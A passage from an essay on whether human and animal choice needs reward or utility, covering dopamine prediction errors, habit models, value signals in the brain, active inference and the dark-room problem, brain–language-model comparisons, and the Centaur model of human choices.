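δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this moment, and V is the total future reward that the animal predicts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. The animal then corrects its prediction by a fraction α of the error:

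V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice with a reward of 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the animal start with no expectations.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Much later | 1 | 0 |

The error now occurs when the light appears instead of when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, the error at the moment it was expected is 0 − 1 = −1.

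The monkeys' neurons followed this pattern. A monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received juice. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice would have come. The neurons responded the same way to juice and to a small piece of apple, but not to a puff of air on the hand.

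A language model also learns from prediction errors, but its error is large whenever an unexpected word appears, whether the word is good news or bad. The reward prediction error shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but only because its formula includes the reward, r. Schultz and colleagues list "access to a measure of reward value" first among the things a brain would need to compute this error.

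That measure seems to reflect the animal's preferences, not just the amount of juice. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compared two even-odds gambles, one paying 0.5 or 0.8 ml of juice and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml, but the animals' choices implied that the second had the higher expected utility. A learning model given the recorded dopamine responses as rewards also came to value the second gamble more.

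Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. This fits a theory based on prediction, but the signal still tracked reward too.

### Food the animal no longer wants

An animal could learn from rewards and still act without considering what a reward is worth now. Researchers test for this with outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing produces food it no longer wants.

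A moderately trained rat presses a lever less when the reward loses its value, but after much more training it often keeps pressing. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes this insensitivity to a changed outcome as a hallmark of habit.

The overtrained rat fits the pattern-completion theory well, because repetition has turned pressing into something like an implicit norm. The moderately trained rat is harder to explain. If it was always hungry at the lever, it has pressed there many times and never held back, yet it stops as soon as the food loses its appeal.

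Leibo and colleagues could answer that fullness is part of the context, like the feast that Alice expects in an hour. The rat predicts that pressing brings food, and also that a full rat doesn't eat. These predictions make pressing unlikely, so the rat doesn't need to compute a value for the food. This answer is less convincing when the food made the rat ill. The rat had always eaten that food eagerly, so something must turn the illness into a reason to avoid it.

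### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) extended this idea to people with a task in which the value of the outcomes kept changing. Each of 17 participants completed about 200 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial, they first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to one of two colored screens 70% of the time and to the other 30%. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money that drifted slowly.

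Suppose character A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen otherwise, while B does the reverse. A participant picks A, lands on blue, and wins. If she follows a model-free strategy, she repeats the choice that was rewarded and picks A again. If she follows a model-based strategy, she uses a mental map of the task and switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to blue. For example, if the win raises her estimate of the blue screen's value from 0.4 to 0.6 and pink stays at 0.4, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and B is worth 0.54.

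The participants combined model-free and model-based values. In the formula that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. They also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won. Choice by precedent predicts this repetition, but it does not explain why winning affected their choices, or why that effect depended on the route to the screen.

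Daw and colleagues also measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. The activity reflected both model-free and model-based value, although they had expected it to reflect only model-free errors. The model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based.

A network with the recent trials in its context could learn to predict these choices. But its training examples would have to come from people who already cared about winning money, so its success would not show that people can make them without reward.

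### Habits without stored values

Some researchers think a habit is only a tendency to repeat choices. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a two-part model in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, and Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig also present it in *Habits without values* (2019). The goal-directed part estimates the value of each action from past rewards and knowledge of the task. The habit part strengthens whatever action the animal takes in a situation, regardless of the result. A weighted combination of the two determines what the animal does.

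The habit part counts every action, including those the goal-directed part chose. If an animal keeps choosing an action because it brings a reward, that action gradually becomes a habit. In one simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the odds switched. The goal-directed part soon favored B, but the habit part still favored A until the simulated animal had begun to choose B consistently. This explains why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it doesn't want, even if it has no stored value for the press.

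The habit part works much like the version of Alice who chose a builder by counting whom she had called before. But Miller and colleagues explain only habits this way and use value to explain goal-directed choices. They also classify model-free learning as value-based, although many researchers had equated it with habit, partly because Daw and colleagues found that model-free and model-based signals overlap in the brain.

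### Is there a value signal at all?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally uses values, even for deliberate choices. By value they mean a single number for each option, on one scale that covers food, money, free time and everything else. Many researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents such numbers.

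A good deal of evidence supports that view. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which the same brain regions responded to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. Activity in part of these regions also tracked the rate at which people traded money for attractive faces. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, orbitofrontal neurons that respond to a smell associated with a juice respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

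Hayden and Niv reply that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, including attention and planned movements, will correlate with the inferred value. They also point to a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. If the neurons represented B's own value, the alternative should not have mattered. Some later studies found steadier responses, but most found that the responses depended on the alternatives.

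A stricter test would be to check whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this when they wrote their paper.

People's choices can also conflict with the idea of stored values. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. Later, they chose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair. They tended to pick the one from the punishment pair, although it sometimes brought a punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward. They seem to have learned which option to pick within each pair, rather than a value they could use in any comparison.

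Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns directly which action to take. An action becomes more probable when it turns out better than expected and less probable when it turns out worse. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, their weights after training might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal has found a best action, but the weights do not show that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

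A language model trained with reward may work in much the same way. But learning which actions are "better than expected" still requires a reward signal. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement-learning models presuppose rewards on a common scale, though they say these rewards need not be as consistent as economic values. They therefore still allow reward a role in learning, even though they argue against the brain computing value at the moment of choice.

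Researchers can also test value signals by disturbing them. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation showed that offer values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also reports that stimulation can bias choices, but that damaging or switching off the region has had conflicting effects. The stimulation results are the most direct evidence here against the likelihood account, but they aren't decisive because an electrical current may also affect attention or other processes.

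### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found direct evidence in mice for learning by repetition. They studied the action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an animal's own action was. Let a be 1 for the action the mouse takes, and let A(s) be how strongly it predicted that action after hearing sound s. Then

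action prediction error = a − A(s)

and the prediction changes by a fraction ε of the error:

A(s) ← A(s) + ε × [a − A(s)]

If ε is 0.5 and the mouse turns left every time it hears the sound, the error falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, just as the juice error did. But this formula has no r, so the numbers are the same whether the mouse finds water or an empty port.

In the experiment, thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. Whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high indicated which of two side ports would give water. A correct choice earned 2 microliters. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, which is at its back end.

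In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it got none, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it hardly responded to water. Several results suggest that the tail signal reflected how unexpected the turn was:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed or turning angle did not explain this.
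- It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mouse was making a familiar movement.
- It did not change significantly when the researchers tripled the water or withheld it.

Greenstreet and colleagues then produced the signal artificially. After 150 normal trials, they used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain whenever the sound favored a turn to the opposite side. The mice became more likely to choose that side, but the change built up over many trials in the session, so the stimulation did not push them into the turn directly. They neither sought nor avoided the place where they received the stimulation, so they didn't seem to find it pleasant or unpleasant.

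Stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice had no significant effect in this task. But when mice could choose freely between ports, they preferred the port where they received this stimulation, as they would if it were a reward. Stimulating the tail of the striatum did not produce this preference.

Destroying the tail of the striatum before training slowed the mice's learning and lowered the best performance they reached. Temporarily silencing cells there had no significant effect early in training, but its effect began to grow once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

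One weakness is that Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, which suggested that the optical fibers had missed the tail of the striatum. They checked six of these mice and found the fiber in the wrong place in all six. Other laboratories have also found that dopamine in the tail does not respond to reward. Those laboratories did find responses to threats, such as air puffs, as did Greenstreet and colleagues in their own mice. Different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

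The researchers also simulated the task. A learner that used only action prediction errors never did better than chance, because it started by turning left and right at random and learned to repeat those random turns. A learner that used only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one that used both learned faster. In the combined model, learning from reward first made the choices consistent, and repetition then turned them into habits that could take over control of behavior.

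### Hunger, pain and a thirsty mouse

Leibo and colleagues place pattern completion in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, so their theory does not rule out reward signals in the striatum. They also hold that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. By that standard, dopamine recordings can't refute their theory, but the theory also gives us no reason to think the brain works without reward. If the theory is meant to explain what produces a choice, it has to account for bodily needs.

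Hunger is the easiest case, because it can enter Alice's workspace like any other fact. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* instead uses a model in which the body's state changes the reward prediction error, which fits data on dopamine responses. Both approaches predict that a hungry animal will eat, the first because hungry animals usually do and the second because food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

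Pain is harder to explain, because a baby or a mouse can't have learned about burns from culture. Evolution could have built in a few reactions, such as pulling away from heat, but not the right response to clouds of tones, and the mice had no one to copy it from.

A predictor could still learn the tone task if its context included the fact that it would get water, just as the sentence "Alice enjoyed her snack" made the banana more likely. If the mouse turns left half the time, and after a high tone gets water when it turns left but not when it turns right, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a left turn, given the tone and the water, 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. Adding "this mouse gets water" to the context therefore makes the correct choice certain without using a utility. But adding "this mouse gets no water" would make the wrong choice certain. Something has to select the first sentence when the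 mouse is thirsty, and whatever does so is effectively a reward signal.

The sentence would also have to distinguish amounts. In some sessions, Greenstreet and colleagues made one port deliver 6 microliters while the other still delivered 2. A mouse that only expected to get water would have no reason to prefer the larger amount. If we add a sentence for each amount and a rule for choosing among them, we have given the mouse a ranking of outcomes.

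The theory explains people better than mice, because people can copy others. The simulated learner stayed at chance because it repeated its own early choices, which were random. If it had learned from a trained mouse that always turned the correct way, repetition would have been enough, as it may be for Hadza boys who copy bows that already work.

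## Reaching for food: the predictive-brain account of action

The thirsty mouse had no one to copy, so something inside it had to make it prefer having water. Some neuroscientists think a prediction can do this. In their theory, an animal expects its body to have enough food and water, and it moves until that expectation comes true. If they are right, a theory of choice could explain hunger and thirst without adding rewards or utilities.

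### Predicting the senses

The theory starts with perception. Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who noticed in the 19th century that the eye's signals are much poorer than what we see. For example, a small apple nearby and a larger one farther away can cast the same image on the eye, so the brain has to use what it already knows to infer which one is there.

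The brain is thought to do this in layers. When we read, it uses the meaning of a phrase to predict the words, the words to predict the letters, and the letters to predict lines and edges. Each layer sends its prediction down, and the layer below sends back the error, which is the difference between the prediction and its input. The higher layer then revises its prediction, and this repeats until the errors are as small as possible.

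How much an error changes a prediction depends on precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable each source is. In the simplest case, the new estimate is a weighted average. Suppose Alice expects an apple to weigh 200 grams, but it feels like 120 in her hand. If she trusts both equally, her new estimate is 160. If she trusts her hand nine times as much as her expectation, it is (200 + 9 × 120)/10 = 128.

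The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalized this idea into the free energy principle. It holds that living things stay alive by avoiding surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of what they sense. A language model's training error is the same kind of quantity. An animal can't calculate its surprise directly, so it reduces free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. Under some simplifying assumptions, free energy amounts to prediction error. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) compares how an organism predicts its future sensations to how a language model predicts text.

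### How a prediction moves a hand

A brain can remove a prediction error by changing its prediction or by changing its sensory input. Active inference is the theory that organisms do both, and that all movement is a way of changing sensory input to match a prediction.

Adams and colleagues explain the mechanism with the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, a thigh muscle suddenly stretches. Sensors in the muscle signal this to the spinal cord, where nerve cells make the muscle contract until the sensors return to their original state.

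In this account, voluntary movement uses the same reflex circuit. When Alice is about to pick up an apple, her brain sends her spinal cord a prediction of what the sensors in her arm would signal during the reach. The sensors signal that the arm is still, and the spinal cord turns the difference into a muscle contraction. The difference shrinks as her arm moves. The reflex determines which muscles to use, based on the brain's prediction of how the movement will feel.

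Some experiments on monkeys fit this account. Stimulating one point in the motor cortex activated either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how bent the arm was. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place, wherever it had started. A fixed command to one muscle would not have these effects. Critics object that such stimulation is unnatural and may override the brain's normal signals. Adams and colleagues also found that the connections descending from the motor cortex mostly resemble those that carry predictions down through the visual system. But these results show only that the signals specify a goal for the movement, and we could call such signals instructions just as easily as predictions.

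### Why the brain has to discount its senses

When Alice starts to reach, sensory signals correctly place her hand in her lap. If her brain relied entirely on these signals, it would drop the prediction and her hand would stay there. Suppose the apple is 30 cm from her hand. With equal weight on the prediction and the senses, her brain's first estimate puts her hand at 15 cm, so the reflex is driven only half as strongly as it would be by the full prediction. The estimate falls to 3 cm if the senses get nine times as much weight as the prediction, and she hardly moves, but it rises to 27 cm if the weights are reversed.

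In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) simulated this with a model that predicted it would press on something. The model pressed normally if it gave its senses much less weight during the movement. When predictions and senses had equal weight, the movement was about half its full size, and giving the senses more weight weakened it further.

Brown and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people can't tickle themselves. In a related task, participants feel a force and then reproduce it, either by pressing on themselves directly or by controlling a robot. They press harder when they do it directly, as if their own touch felt weaker. People with schizophrenia, who sometimes believe that others control their movements, reproduce the force more accurately.

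People feel even an experimenter's touch less strongly while they are moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before they start. The brain can't predict that touch from the movement, so the finding supports the view that the brain discounts the senses more broadly, over the older explanation that it predicts the sensations each movement will cause and cancels them.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) points out that people can also monitor a movement while making it. If something disturbs a reach, they see the problem and correct it. Perhaps the brain discounts what the arm feels but not what the eyes see. It would then represent both where the hand is and where it should be, which is close to having a belief and a separate desire.

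### Choosing between eating and waiting

The reflex explains how Alice reaches for the apple, but not why she predicts reaching instead of sitting still. In 2015, Friston and others proposed that people compare courses of action by their expected free energy:

G = KL(Q‖C) + ambiguity

Here Q is the probability of each outcome if Alice takes a course of action, and C is a distribution that describes her preferred outcomes. The KL divergence between them, called the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain she would be about what she will observe even if she knew the true state of the world. The lower G is, the more likely she is to take that course of action.

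Suppose C is 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry. If Alice eats, she has a 95% chance of being fed, and if she waits, 30%. The risks, using natural logarithms, are

eat: 0.95 × log(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.1) = 0.02

wait: 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) = 1.03

With no ambiguity, eating is better. The result depends entirely on C, as we can see by changing it and leaving Alice's beliefs about food alone:

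| Preferred outcomes | Risk of eating | Risk of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed 0.9, hungry 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.03 | Eat |
| Fed 0.3, hungry 0.7 | 0.96 | 0 | Wait |

Ambiguity gives people a reason to seek information. Suppose Alice picks up a tin that is equally likely to contain tuna or cat food, and she doesn't mind which word she reads on the label. The risk is then zero whether or not she turns on a lamp. In the dark she can only guess the word, so each reading has a probability of 0.5 whatever is in the tin, and the ambiguity is log 2, or about 0.69. With the lamp on, the ambiguity is zero, so she turns it on.

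### Is the preference distribution a utility function?

C works as a preference rather than a forecast, even though Friston and his coauthors define preferred outcomes as "outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". During a famine, Alice might correctly expect to be hungry most days and still have a C of 0.9 for being fed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the risk term as measuring surprise against the goal "rather than against the prediction itself". *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) applies the formula to a chatbot that adapts to its user. It replaces the ordinary probability of the next observation with a preference distribution, and calls this substitution "the central modeling step of active inference".

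We can compare C with utility directly by setting U(o) = log C(o). The risk then splits into two parts:

−KL(Q‖C) = Σ Q(o) U(o) − Σ Q(o) log Q(o)

The first sum is the expected utility, which is −0.22 for eating and −1.64 for waiting. The rest is the entropy of Q, which is larger when the outcome is less certain. So minimizing risk means maximizing the sum of expected utility and entropy.

The bonus can lead to strange choices. A guaranteed meal has a risk of log(1/0.9), or 0.11, while a 95% chance of a meal has a risk of only 0.02. A 90% chance has a risk of zero, because it matches C exactly. Someone who maximized expected utility and preferred being fed would always take the guaranteed meal.

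Ambiguity removes some or all of this bonus. If the uncertainty is pure noise, so that Alice would learn nothing from the outcome, ambiguity cancels the bonus completely and G is simply the expected utility with its sign reversed. Otherwise, a bonus for learning remains. The preference distribution is therefore a utility function on a logarithmic scale, to which the theory adds a bonus for information. In expected utility theory, information is worth having only if it could improve a later choice or if people enjoy it. Researchers could test this difference by offering people information they can't use.

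The formula that combined Alice's habits with her utilities also contained a KL divergence, but that divergence measured distance from her usual actions rather than from the outcomes she wants.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* argues that standard methods can infer an agent's future sensations without expected free energy. A theory of action with no separate preferences may therefore be possible, but it would have to explain why anyone seeks food.

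### The dark-room problem

One objection to this account is that animals that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because they could predict darkness and always be right. Friston has replied to this objection several times, including in Friston, Thornton and Clark's *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012).

One answer is that surprise depends on what an animal expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room, because evolution and experience have led them to expect something else. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might feel at home there. Another answer is curiosity: Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that reducing prediction error over the long term leads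 animals to explore, and so to leave the room.

The first answer requires an expectation that resists evidence. After three hungry days in the room, a good learner would predict a fourth, but to leave, Alice has to keep predicting that she will be fed. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this as a bias toward optimism, in which agents predict that they will have enough food and water and act when they don't.

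In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark attribute this stubbornness to precision. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, as when children adopt their parents' goals. No prediction always takes priority, and they cite hunger strikers as an example. This is close to the theory of Leibo and colleagues, in which habits and other people's behavior also shape what a person does.

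### Can a prediction be a desire?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. If Alice mistakenly believes there is an apple in the bowl, she should change her belief. If she wants an apple in the bowl, she has a reason to put one there.

Active inference can explain a hungry rat's behavior without separating desires from beliefs. The rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry. Yon and colleagues object that one state can't both drive action and track the world. A prediction needs high precision to cause action, but giving it more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. They also point to people with addictions, who can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong urge to take it.

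The philosopher Colin Klein makes a related objection, which *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) illustrates with contaminated water. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, or a thirsty person could conclude that it was false instead of drinking. But it must also change as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need exceptions for almost everything else that could go wrong. With a separate desire, she can just stop wanting that water. The rats that became ill after eating pose the same problem.

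In a short unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020), Klein also questions whether a brain that passes on only errors could work fast enough. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. Describing the error completely would take as much information as describing the elephant, so sending only the error would save nothing. A signal that meant only "wrong" would take less information, but the brain would then need many guesses, like a parent offering one food after another to a fussy toddler. Klein accepts that prediction errors are useful in particular systems, including vision and learning from reward.

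Andy Clark answers the objections about desire in *Beyond desire?* (2019) by arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to cause actions. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, Alice predicts what she would sense if she were already eating, then acts to remove the difference between that prediction and what she senses. The strength of her desire is the precision of the prediction.

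Clark's answer doesn't explain what sets the precision. If precision rises when food would do Alice good and falls when the food is poisoned, it tracks value, and the theory now accounts for desire through the weight given to a prediction instead of the prediction itself. Junker and colleagues warn against explaining these changes in precision by an agent who adjusts it at will, because that agent's choices would need explaining too.

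Junker and colleagues argue that researchers have been treating two theories as one. In the optimistic theory, a person has only predictions, some of which are too firmly held to revise. In the preference theory, which uses expected free energy, the standard models store beliefs about the world in two tables and preferred outcomes in a third. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue but finds only blue. It learns that its world is blue and still prefers red. They conclude that the agent has a desire, even if its designers call it something else.

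An agent could instead learn its preferences with the same rule it uses to learn its beliefs. Sajid and colleagues simulated agents that came to prefer whatever they observed most often. Agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in a village restaurant. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and orders it for the rest of its life. The taste of the food makes no difference, whereas the folk-music listener in Leibo and colleagues' example remembered enjoying the music.

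Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can be simple or complete, but not both. Their case is strong against models that use expected free energy, since changing C changes what Alice does without changing her beliefs. Some defenders still reject the distinction between belief and desire. *Born to Act*, for example, defines desire as an inference that starts from the agent's feelings and ends with the precision of its plans. That may describe the process correctly, but the feelings it starts from are already good or bad for the agent.

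On one reading that Junker and colleagues discuss, the free energy principle means only that anything that keeps itself going can be described as if it minimized free energy, however it works inside. An animal with desires would fit that description too, so on this reading the principle can't settle the dispute.

### What a person does and what a person feels

Leibo and colleagues say active inference is consistent with their theory. In their example, you hear an unexpected noise, your brain predicts that turning your head will bring the source into view, and your head turns. They think people follow norms in a similar way. Someone who has learned that people like them queue silently in libraries predicts that they will do the same, and then queues silently.

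But the two theories differ in what Alice predicts. In active inference, she predicts her own sensations, such as the feeling of an apple in her hand or a full stomach. In the pattern-completion theory, she predicts what a person like her does, and she could predict someone else's actions in the same way. Combining the theories would require the brain to translate "Alice eats the apple" into the sensations of reaching, grasping and chewing.

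A predictive account of action would have to distinguish predictions that people try to fulfill from those they try to prevent. Suppose Alice often spills her coffee. A good predictor would expect her to spill it again, but she doesn't try to make that happen. In active inference, high precision or a preference for dry clothes can explain why she holds the cup carefully. Leibo and colleagues could add the sentence "Alice is trying not to spill her coffee" to the context, but they would then have to explain why she is trying.

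Leibo and colleagues' claim of consistency also depends on which version of active inference they mean. The optimistic version fits their claim better, because it has no separate store of preferences and its stubborn predictions can include learned norms. But they cite a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which uses expected free energy and describes preferences as beliefs about what an agent will do and encounter. If Junker and colleagues are right that these beliefs work as desires, the book's version contains what Leibo and colleagues wanted to remove.

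Active inference could still fill a gap in their theory. Expectations of warmth, food and an undamaged body could be present from birth, so a baby wouldn't need a culture to teach it to avoid pain. The theory would then explain action by both bodily and social expectations, and would need a rule for weighing them when they conflict, as in a hunger strike.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

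Leibo and colleagues also rely on studies that compare brains with language models. Researchers typically give a person and a model the same text, then test whether the model's internal activity can predict the person's brain activity. In a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and others, a language model could predict most of the explainable variance (the variation that isn't noise) in the brain's language network. Models matched the brain better if they were better at predicting the next word, but not if they were better at other language tasks.

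In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and others reported recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to a podcast. They found signs that people's brains predicted words before they heard them and registered surprise afterward. The brain activity also reflected context. A language model represents "bank" differently in "river bank" and "money bank", and representations that vary with context like this captured activity in higher language areas that a single fixed representation of each word did not.

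Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue that a good match between a network and the brain doesn't necessarily mean that the brain predicts. To predict text well, a network has to learn about grammar, meaning and topic. A brain needs to represent the same things to understand a sentence, even if it never guesses the next word. A network trained for another purpose, such as translation, could match the brain just as well if it learned the same features. Signals that appear before a word are also hard to interpret, because neighboring words are related. Brain activity that represents "salt and" would help a researcher guess "pepper" even if the listener had not predicted it.

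Later studies have made the match more impressive but haven't settled this question. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and others used a model to generate new sentences that activated chosen parts of the brain. In 2023, Zaid Zada and others studied conversations and found that representations of words appeared in the speaker's brain before the words were spoken and in the listener's brain afterward. The second result is more relevant to action because the speaker was producing the words, but someone who had planned a sentence to achieve a goal would also represent its words before speaking.

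All these studies concern language. Even if the brain predicts the next word of a podcast, it might choose between an apple and a banana in some other way.

### Language models as active inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as unusual active inference agents. In their account, training is like perception, in that the model receives text and adjusts to predict it better. This input is strange because it jumps between speakers, places and centuries, which they compare to overhearing a conversation that changes to a different one every few minutes. A line about a drawn sword might come from history, a fantasy story or a video game, so the model has to allow for many possible worlds. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why models sometimes state false things as facts.

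Training a language model changes its predictions, while acting under active inference changes what will happen. *Math for AI safety* explains that training reduces the KL divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, with the writing held fixed. When Alice eats to reduce her risk, she brings what will happen closer to her preferences, which stay fixed.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that language models act too. People carry out plans that models suggest, other software uses their output, and some of their text ends up on the internet. What the models mostly lacked in 2023 was a way to perceive the results. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what a model had done returned to it. Kulveit and colleagues expected this to change in three ways:

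- Developers could train new models on text that older models had published online.
- They could train a model on its conversations with users.
- They could update a model continuously from its own outputs and people's responses.

They predicted that faster feedback would make models more aware of themselves, just as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. They also predicted that models would start changing the world to match their own predictions, even if nobody had trained them to act as agents.

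Agents now see many of the results of their actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent that runs its code and finds out whether it works, and another that deletes a file and can no longer open it. But this feedback reaches the model mostly as text in its context. It changes the weights only if developers later train on records of what the agent did. The agent also has no body to keep alive, so it has nothing like Alice's expectation of being fed.

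*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that modern language models do not use actions in the formal sense of reinforcement learning or neuroscience. It describes a theory in which each area of the cortex has one function that predicts the result of an action and another that selects an action for the current task. A language model uses the same network to write a command and to predict the computer's reply. The agent's software then supplies the real reply.

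Suppose an agent predicts that its code will pass a test, and the test fails. It could fix the code, or predict another failure and give up. Both reduce the error, so prediction error alone doesn't determine which it does. Prompting the agent to get the test to pass can make it more likely to fix the code, and so can earlier training that rewarded working code.

Agents now persist until a test passes, which doesn't confirm what Kulveit and colleagues predicted, because developers often train agents with reward. A better test would be to train a model only to predict the results of its own actions, with no reward and no human examples of people pursuing goals. If it came to prefer programs that print the same line every time, it would be seeking predictable input, as in the dark-room problem.

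## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose. Its training only made the choices people had made more probable, and never rewarded good choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than most established psychological models, including several that calculate value.

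### From experiment to text

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote the experiments by hand as plain text. Each document covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions, everything the participant saw, each choice and its result. Special brackets mark the choices.

Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Those weights stayed fixed, and only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, were trained. Only the participants' choices counted toward the training error, so the network was not trained to predict the instructions or the payoffs.

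In each experiment, 90% of the participants were used for training and the other 10% for testing. A model's score is the average negative log probability it gives to the test participants' choices, the same measure used in training, so lower is better. Giving two options equal probability scores log 2, or about 0.69.

### One participant, ten games

In the horizon task, people play a series of games with two slot machines, and the machines' average payoffs change from game to game. The first four plays follow instructions. The participant then gets either one free choice or six. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), includes the start of one participant's session:

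| Game | Instructed plays of J paid | Instructed plays of R paid | Free choices | First free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57, 66 | 29, 38 | 6 | R |
| 2 | 76, 89, 74 | 61 | 6 | R |
| 3 | 54, 65 | 60, 43 | 6 | R |
| 4 | 36, 43 | 57, 49 | 1 | R |
| 5 | 45, 38 | 44, 29 | 1 | R |
| 6 | 77 | 74, 70, 61 | 1 | J |
| 7 | 36, 49, 34 | 50 | 1 | R |
| 8 | 54 | 64, 63, 52 | 6 | J |
| 9 | 57, 72 | 50, 57 | 1 | R |
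| 10 | 26, 52, 27 | 21 | 6 | R |

The participant picked the machine with the higher average in only three of the ten games. But a simple rule fits all ten choices: pick the machine seen less often, or R if both have been seen equally often. A network with the first nine games in its context could give R a high probability in the tenth, even though J had paid more.

This doesn't refute a value-based explanation. The established model for this task learns each machine's value from prediction errors, much like the dopamine formula, and then gives each machine the score

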